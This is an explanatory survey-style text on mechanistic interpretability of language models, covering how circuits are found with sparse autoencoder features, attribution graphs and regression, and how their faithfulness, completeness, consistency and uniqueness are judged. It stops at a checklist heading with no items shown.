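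Models can make similar predictions using different mechanisms. Draye and colleagues illustrate this with two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One spreads information over all positions. The other, trained with a penalty on attention connections, attends to the relevant digits, and to the carry only when there is one. The second model's simple method would be a poor description of the first. Similarly, a circuit of five heads can't fully describe what more than forty heads do in the original GPT-2, unless most of those heads are redundant.

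Researchers could check this by patching the same five heads in the original model. If those heads account for most of the answer there too, retraining has probably removed redundant copies. If they don't, the retrained model computes the answer differently, and its circuit doesn't explain how the original model works.

Explaining the retrained model would still be useful if developers deployed it, because the explanation would then apply to the model people use. But sparse attention doesn't guarantee that each head has only one role. The penalty limits how many tokens a head attends to, and a head that attends to one token at a time can still perform several unrelated functions.

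## Building a circuit from features: the case of indirect object identification

Circuits are hard to describe in terms of whole attention heads when one head has several roles or several heads share one behaviour. Features suit both cases better because one head can write many features and one feature can draw on many heads. To build a circuit, researchers take candidate features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and use ablation or patching to find which ones matter. Kissane and colleagues did this for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small and explained a signal that Wang and colleagues had found but not fully understood.

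### Putting features into the model

An activation equals the sum of its SAE features, the constant offset and the error, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$. Replacing the activation with this sum doesn't change the model's output, but it lets researchers remove one feature by subtracting $f_k d_k$, or patch it by replacing $f_k$ with its value on another prompt, and then let the rest of the model recompute. They keep $\varepsilon$ because leaving it out would slightly degrade the model they are studying.

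A large error may contain the information the researchers are looking for, and nobody can interpret it. To test how much the model depended on this error, Kissane and colleagues first replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves the error out. The logit difference hardly changed in layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in layers 9 to 11, but the KL divergence from the original model was also high, so these SAEs were probably disrupting the model rather than improving it.

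The results ruled out a complete feature circuit for IOI, because the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Kissane and colleagues suggest that earlier layers use general features, such as one for any repeated token, while later layers need a separate feature for each name. Each name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has few chances to learn its feature.

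### Three features at the repeated name

In the IOI circuit, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 write a position signal at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads carry it to the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' results suggested that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" but did not settle the question.

Kissane and colleagues set each layer 5 feature to zero at the second "John", one at a time, over 100 prompts. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error had a minor effect by comparison. Which of the three features mattered depended on the order of the names:

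| Prompt | Where the first "John" is | Most important features |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | After "and" | 44256 |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Before "and" | 7515 and 27535 |

The researchers then looked at the texts that activate these features most. All three features respond to repeated words, and their activation seems to depend on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". Path patching from layer 5 features to the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the same three, so they probably affect the answer by the route Wang and colleagues had described. Ablations in layers 3 and 6 revealed similar features, including one in layer 3 that also responds to "or".

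According to *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), a forum post by the same researchers, all three layer 5 features come mainly from head 5.5. The head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction for both prompts, so a study of whole heads would probably have missed the difference. But the pattern hints at how the head could get the information, because in the second prompt the head attends to the word "and" itself.

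### Testing the explanation without an SAE

The features suggested that the position signal records only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this hypothesis without using the SAE. They ran the model on normal IOI prompts but replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts.

One test used prompts with different names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The other test only changed "and" to "alongside". The researchers measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale from 0% for zero-ablating the same outputs to 100% for leaving them intact.

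The three changes together left 93% of the logit difference, while the single change to "alongside" left only about 43%. Other replacements for "and" had similar effects:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

This is good evidence against the distance explanation. Wang and colleagues had lengthened only the opening of the prompt, which preserves both the distance and the name's place relative to "and", so their test couldn't show which one mattered. The second test also counts against a signal that means "the second name in the sentence", since replacing "and" doesn't change the order of the names.

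The tests don't show that "and" is the whole signal. If it were, and if the model treated the replacement words as completely unrelated to it, much less of the effect should have survived. The model may treat "plus" and "with" as partly equivalent to "and", which would fit the layer 3 feature that also responds to "or", or it may use a second, unidentified cue.

The percentages also depend on the zero-ablation baseline. If the logit difference is 3.5 normally and 1.0 after zero ablation, recovering 43% would mean a logit difference of about 2.1, and the model would still prefer the right name. The percentage measures how much the outputs of two layers contribute, and is only weak evidence of how often the model would make a mistake on a prompt with "alongside".

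The 93% figure is compatible with names being important. Wang and colleagues had found a name signal in the S-inhibition heads, which attend to the second "John". The name is already in the residual stream at that position, so changing what layers 5 and 6 write there probably leaves most of the signal intact.

### How a name mover uses the signal

Kissane and colleagues also traced the signal through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. The SAE for layer 8 was too inaccurate to use, but they could avoid it by multiplying the heads' weights directly:

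$$\left(W_{OV}^{8.6}\, x_{\text{attn}}\right)^{\top} W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x_{\text{resid}}$$

Here $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of the layer 5 attention heads and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the name that the name mover head may attend to. Splitting both into SAE features gives a table of feature pairs, as in QK attribution. The researchers examined the attention score of the name after "and", where four query-side features for repeated words and two key-side features for names after "and" form eight pairs. These eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the table's entries over 100 prompts, while all entries involving an error term explained about 15%.

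The pairs have opposite effects on the two kinds of prompt. If "John" comes after "and", they lower the score of the name after "and", which steers the name mover away from "John". If "John" comes before "and", they raise the score of the name after "and", which is "Mary". In the second case, head 8.6 promotes the right name as well as inhibiting the wrong one, so "S-inhibition" describes only part of what it does. The analysis covers only one path through one S-inhibition head, and the others may work differently.

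### Following a feature back through the prompt

To find out where a feature came from without ablating anything, Kissane and colleagues use recursive direct feature attribution. It works on any prompt:

1. Choose an active attention feature and split its activation by source token.
2. At the most important source token, use a residual-stream SAE to find which features the heads read.
3. Choose one of those features and split it into contributions from the embeddings and from every earlier attention and MLP layer.
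4. Split an important attention layer's contribution into attention features, choose one, and start again.

This is fast, because with the attention patterns fixed it takes only the stored activations from one run and some matrix multiplications.

One example is the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", where the next word should be "he". A layer 10 attention feature that promotes "he" and "his" gets its largest contribution, 0.52, from the token "is". The SAE's error accounts for 0.13 of that, the largest part. The researchers instead traced a feature that contributed 0.06 and found contributions to it from the layer 5 MLP (3.14), layer 2 attention (2.61) and layer 3 attention (2.21). The top feature in layer 2 attention responds to tokens that follow "Dave", so the model seems to pass information about Dave through "is".

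The path from "Dave" is plausible but accounts for only a small part of the original feature. The chosen feature supplied about an eighth of the contribution from "is", and the researchers had to stop at its largest source, the layer 5 MLP, because the method follows only attention layers. Even if each step is sensible, the chain can leave out most of the computation, so recursive attribution is better for suggesting a circuit than for confirming one. It would also miss the main mechanism of IOI, because it holds attention patterns fixed, so changes in the name movers' queries have no effect.

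### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature, because removing every feature of every layer one at a time would take too many runs. They use SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, and treat every feature and every error term as a possible node in the circuit.

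"Sparse Feature Circuits" compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and chooses a measure $m$, such as the difference between the model's log probabilities for a plural and a singular verb. It estimates the effect of patching each feature with integrated gradients, using ten points between the feature's activations on the two prompts. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

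The researchers average the effects over many prompts and keep the nodes above a threshold. They score the connections similarly, holding all nodes in between fixed. Suppose patching feature $u$ raises its activation by 2, each unit of $u$ directly raises a later feature by 0.5, and each unit of the later feature raises $m$ by 0.3. The connection's score is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The attention patterns aren't fixed, so this score can include a feature's influence on where heads attend, but it doesn't separate that from the feature's influence on what the heads copy.

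To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ reproduces, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculate faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average score and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every node set to its average. If these are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

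Marks and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They compared circuits made of features with circuits made of neurons:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes that explained most of the behaviour | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |

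They tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early nodes respond to particular words, which differed between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

The comparison with neurons is less one-sided than it looks, partly because an error term counts as a single node even though it is a whole vector and may contain a lot of information. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, even in the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite view of neurons, as its title indicates.

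### What the attention features did

To study sentences with a relative clause more closely, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to label by hand. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223, but each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour.

In both models, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the relative clause starts and ends. At the end of the clause, attention features bring in the subject's number, and later features promote the matching verb form. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on singular nouns inside it. In each model, the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause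 circuit.

Attention features also revealed two mechanisms behind an apparently simple behaviour. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text from a large corpus by how the model predicted the next token, and computed circuits for thousands of groups. One group contained lists such as "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". In layer 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M, some attention features increase many different numbers and letters by one. Others activate when a word was last followed by a particular number, such as 3. The model uses both kinds to predict 4. The researchers call evaluating these automatically computed circuits an open problem.

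### Using a circuit to change a classifier

A feature circuit is useful if people can read it well enough to decide what to remove. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender.

They found a circuit of 67 features in Pythia-70M and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One was a layer 3 attention feature that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and promotes words such as "husband". They set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

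| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender bias didn't return after retraining on the same biased data. Removing random features had almost no effect. The researchers didn't need examples of male nurses or female professors to find the problem, which is an advantage over methods that require balanced labels.

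The results for Gemma-2-2B were weaker before retraining, with 76.0% accuracy for profession. A simpler method that compared biographies with 20 hand-picked keywords reached 90.2%. Retraining raised the feature-based method to 95.0%. The experiment shows that people can identify features that carry gender information, but it doesn't test whether the connections in the circuit are right, because only the choice of nodes affects the classifier.

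### Error terms and misleading averages

Marks and colleagues repeated the agreement tests without the error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. This is partly because an error in the residual stream affects everything the stream carries at that point, including information from all earlier layers.

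*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post on a partial replication in Gemma-2-2B, found the same pattern. In the published circuit for relative clauses, attention brings in the subject's number only at layer 16 of 26, and important error nodes appear on the final word of the clause. The researchers speculate that these errors contain intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, which an SAE for any single layer would miss.

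The replication also found that averaging faithfulness over prompts can overstate how well a circuit works. If the full model scores 0.6 on a prompt and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, a circuit that scores 0.9 has a faithfulness of 4. One such prompt and nine with a faithfulness of 0.4 average 0.76, although the circuit reproduces less than half of the behaviour on nine of the ten. When the researchers kept only prompts on which the model clearly favoured the right verb, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

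This doesn't show that the original results were inflated. The replication chose nodes by plain attribution patching, and the formula of Marks and colleagues averages $m$ before dividing, so a single prompt with a tiny denominator has much less influence. But either kind of average can hide the fact that a circuit works on only half the prompts.

Mean ablation has another weakness. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that in a large graph, a search can choose ablations whose damage cancels out. A small circuit may then give the right answer even though it lacks important parts.

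### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Sparse feature circuits usually describe a whole task, whereas *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains one output on one prompt. It replaces the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A concept that several layers would each amplify can then appear as one feature, which keeps the graphs shorter.

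They add the transcoders' errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on the prompt. As with ordinary transcoders, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is then its activation times a weight, but the weight now also includes routes through the heads' OV circuits. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

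With the errors added back, the rewritten model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Without them, the largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly difficult, since the researchers excluded those where the model was more than 80% confident. Matching outputs doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanism, so the researchers check their graphs by changing features in the original model. They report that the effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions.

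Freezing the attention patterns leaves out the QK circuits. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend.

The omission would be worse for IOI. A graph of this kind could show name movers copying "Mary", but not why they attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The position signal helps determine that choice, and the layer 5 features that Kissane and colleagues found affect the answer largely through it.

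Cross-layer transcoders also have a different causal structure from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer version moved the Copenhagen features to the first layer, so its graph didn't show this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong. Training also takes a lot of compute, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers can reuse the trained transcoders on any number of prompts.

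### Cheaper searches

Some methods look for a circuit using only recorded activations, without interventions or gradients. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) use an SAE to find the circuit's heads rather than to interpret features. They compare IOI prompts with prompts that have no clear right answer, such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Andrej gave the model to". They average each head's output over all token positions and train an SAE with 200 features on only ten examples. Each head's code for a prompt is the index of its most active feature.

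A head scores highly if it has codes that appear only on the real task:

$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|}$$

$P_h$ is the set of codes the head uses on IOI prompts, and $N_h$ is the set it uses on the other prompts. If a head uses codes 3, 17 and 42 on IOI prompts and codes 3 and 8 on the others, two of its four codes are unique to IOI, so it scores 0.5.

Including training, this takes less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small. On three well-studied tasks, it matched the known circuits better than three older methods, except that one of them, ACDC, was better at finding connections for a task about Python documentation. It also found IOI's negative name movers, which the older methods had struggled to identify. But a code can differ between the two sets even if later layers ignore the difference, so a high score makes a head worth patching but doesn't show that it affects the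 answer. Averaging over positions also discards information about where in the prompt the head acted.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, connect features by sparse regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features at two places in a model over many inputs and predicts the later ones from the earlier ones:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \|Z_{\text{later}} - A^\top Z_{\text{earlier}}\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

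The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's connections. The order of the layers determines their direction.

They first tested the method on the heads and MLPs of small transformers with known circuits, covering 16 synthetic tasks and IOI. It averaged 3.16 errors in the connections, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients, but took 16 seconds per task instead of 49. Most of its errors were missing connections.

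On the biography task, the researchers compared CircuitLasso with the method of Marks and colleagues. The times leave out the manual work of interpreting features, and the accuracies are for profession after retraining:

| Model | Time, Marks and colleagues | Time, CircuitLasso | Accuracy, Marks and colleagues | Accuracy, CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s | 37 s | 93.1% | 94.2% |
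| Gemma-2-2B | 371 s | 47 s | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908 s | 107 s | 96.0% | 96.9% |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight times faster, but here it only ranked the features of a single layer by how well they predicted the profession. Yin and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of multilayer circuits.

Their multilayer circuit for GPT-2 Small shows the main risk of relying on regression. It links a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self". The researchers call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occurred together in the example sentences. An ablation could test such a link, since removing the hunger feature should change the "-self" feature only if the model uses the connection.

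## Judging a finished circuit

Every search for a circuit returns something, and a diagram of sensibly labelled heads and features is easy to believe. A reviewer should ask whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, whether the model needs it, and whether it has missing or superfluous parts. They should also ask whether the same parts recur on other prompts, whether they are specific to the task, whether another method finds them, and whether the explanation predicts new cases. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that researchers typically test only sufficiency and necessity.

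### Sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it, which is what faithfulness measures. It is necessary if ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

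$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the model's accuracy is 100% when intact, 80% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6.

A sufficient circuit can still leave out a backup. Suppose heads A and B send the same signal, either is enough, and the circuit includes only A. The circuit and the full model both have a logit difference of 3.5. But if researchers remove A from both, the full model stays at 3.5 because B takes over, while the circuit falls to 0. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their IOI circuit for completeness, which means that the circuit $C$ should respond to damage as the full model $M$ does. For a set $K$ of the circuit's parts, the mismatch is

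$$\left|\,\text{LD}(C \setminus K) - \text{LD}(M \setminus K)\,\right|$$

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing one part at a time is a poor test of minimality, because a backup name mover does little until the regular name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues instead kept a part if removing it made a difference once some other set of parts had been removed. Their 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so tests of completeness and minimality can check only some of them.

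### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score with small changes to the procedure:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Much higher |
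| Insert values from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower, but clearly so only for nodes |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Ablating the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those that aren't part of the explanation, while ablating edges keeps only the connections that are. The IOI explanation consists of specific connections at specific positions, so edge ablation at those positions tests it most directly. This test gave a median score well over 100%, which means the proposed circuit overshoots the full model's result instead of reproducing it.

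The scores also varied widely across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

There may be no single correct procedure, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its true circuit is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its values are swapped for those from another input, but essential when they are set to zero, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing three search methods based on swapped values, and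 all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model predicts.

### Benchmark results

A faithfulness score also depends on the circuit's size. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues therefore measures faithfulness $f$ at many sizes and combines the results in two scores:

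$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $k$ is the proportion of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding parts that help the model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the model, including parts that hurt its performance, such as negative name movers, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.9 for the other half, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is 0.3.

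In 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a shared task based on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CMD scores on hidden test prompts. The next table gives some of these scores, and its last three rows are new entries.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
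|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Drop edges whose effect changes sign between samples | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Score whole paths instead of edges | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

IOI in GPT-2 Small no longer separates good methods from each other. The new methods' gains also don't reliably carry over to other tasks and models. Dropping edges with unstable signs gave the best results on IOI but did much worse than plain attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama, although that test has only 50 questions.

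The average of four methods also had the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small, 2.43. A single series of circuits can't have both this CPR and a CMD of 0.03, because if faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The same method must have produced different circuits for the two scores, so a circuit can only be called the best for a particular goal.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee the right connections either. The benchmark includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, and measures how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Variants of attribution patching did so 71% to 81% of the time. The variant that used mean values did slightly better than the one that used matched prompts (78% against 73%), although its CMD in GPT-2 Small was far worse (0.29 against 0.03). The two measures come from different models, so the comparison is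 only suggestive.

A second track tests whether methods can isolate a concept within an activation. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better there than the activation's raw coordinates, while a supervised method that learns which directions to swap did best.

### Do the same parts recur, and only for this task?

Li and Subramani tested consistency and specificity on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

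EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP) scored the model's parts on each of 1,000 examples per task, and the top 10% formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these example circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits, measured on 200 new examples.

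| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation.

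The result is less clear for attention heads than it appears in the table. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks and each circuit has 24 parts, so the circuits for any two tasks were bound to be nearly identical. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up 51% to 74% of each task's circuit, and the gap was still close to zero. But every ablation also removed MLP blocks.

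The closest test of heads ablated only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, which included most of the heads. Removing these parts usually hurt other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from. Addition was the exception. Removing the parts specific to its circuit cost it 95% of its accuracy, while other tasks lost 25%.

The scoring may also favour general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani scored parts by their effect on the log probability of the right answer. Unlike the logit difference, this measure can give a high score to a head for raising the logits of both names in an IOI prompt.

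All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Head 4.10 gave 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text. The other two, 9.21 and 15.18, are in the middle half of the model's 28 layers. Head 9.21 attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions, while 15.18 gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI prompts. These two heads may help find the relevant tokens in any task, but the evidence is only attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, which don't show what the heads copy.

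### Feature circuits

SAE features might be expected to combine the consistency of heads with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with public SAEs for the residual stream after each layer:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 91% or more on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
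| Average circuit size | Up to 24 parts | 2,242 neurons | 226 features |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and used a tenth as many units, but they were not much more consistent. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. SAEs with four times as many features didn't help.

The IOI results suggest one reason for the low reuse. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This fits Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that later layers need a separate feature for each name. A circuit could then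 follow the same steps on every prompt with different features, and counting shared features would not reveal this.

The experiment didn't use attention SAEs. It also held the reconstruction errors fixed, so any information in them remained after every ablation. In one layer, the SAE left 53% of the variance on these prompts unexplained.

### Do other methods and samples give the same circuit?

For the same task and model, EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average overlap of 0.23. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 24 parts that share nine have an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani didn't run exact activation patching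 on the parts that only one method found, which would help show which method was wrong.

Effects measured by exact patching also vary across prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect in GPT-2 Small was often about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

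One study searched for circuits many times in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three tasks. Circuits found on random resamples of the same prompts had an average overlap of 0.56. With new datasets or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 0.80. The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one pair of settings produced circuits with six and nine connections that shared only one, an overlap of 0.071. However, every circuit in this comparison gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that don't work is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable. The overlap score also counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing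 periphery would look unstable.

### Several explanations can fit equally well

More prompts should reduce sampling noise, but more than one explanation may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

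The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that gave the right answer every time. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found perfect matches for both in the same network. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks had fewer.

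XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, which leaves room for many explanations. A language model's behaviour on thousands of varied prompts should rule out more of them, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the simplest circuit didn't reduce the candidates to one in their experiments.

### Recovering the greater-than circuit

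Researchers can also test a new method on a behaviour they already understand. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small assigns more probability to two-digit endings greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues traced this to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks whether cross-layer transcoders recover this mechanism.

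The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, selected the features with the most influence on this one prompt, and measured which years each feature promoted for other starting years. Many of the features were clearly relevant, but they didn't work like the neurons:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promotes years after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
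- Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 1711, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.
- A third promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.
- One promotes even numbers after odd ones, and is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

The test partly succeeded. The transcoder yielded relevant features without hand-designed experiments, but its graph wouldn't have led a reader to the known explanation. One likely reason is that Goodfire selected features on a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many. The researchers also measured each feature in isolation and didn't ablate features to see which account better describes the model. The test doesn't cover attention heads, because these transcoders replace only MLP layers.

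### The case for circuits

Overlap between the circuits for different tasks may reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the method. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn general operations and reuse them, which could help them to generalise. If head 15.18 finds the relevant tokens in any prompt, it belongs in many circuits. The task-specific part would then be the signal that reaches the head, such as the features in its queries, and ablating the whole head can't reveal that. Because of the overlap, deleting a model's addition heads and MLP blocks to remove its ability to add should be expected to harm other abilities too.

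Non-uniqueness matters less if the goal is prediction or control because, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can be useful for these purposes even if others fit equally well. For example, Kissane and colleagues' finding that "alongside" weakens the IOI position signal holds whether or not another circuit fits the original prompts. Researchers can also use such experiments to decide between rival explanations, which they can't do with a higher faithfulness score alone.

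### A checklist

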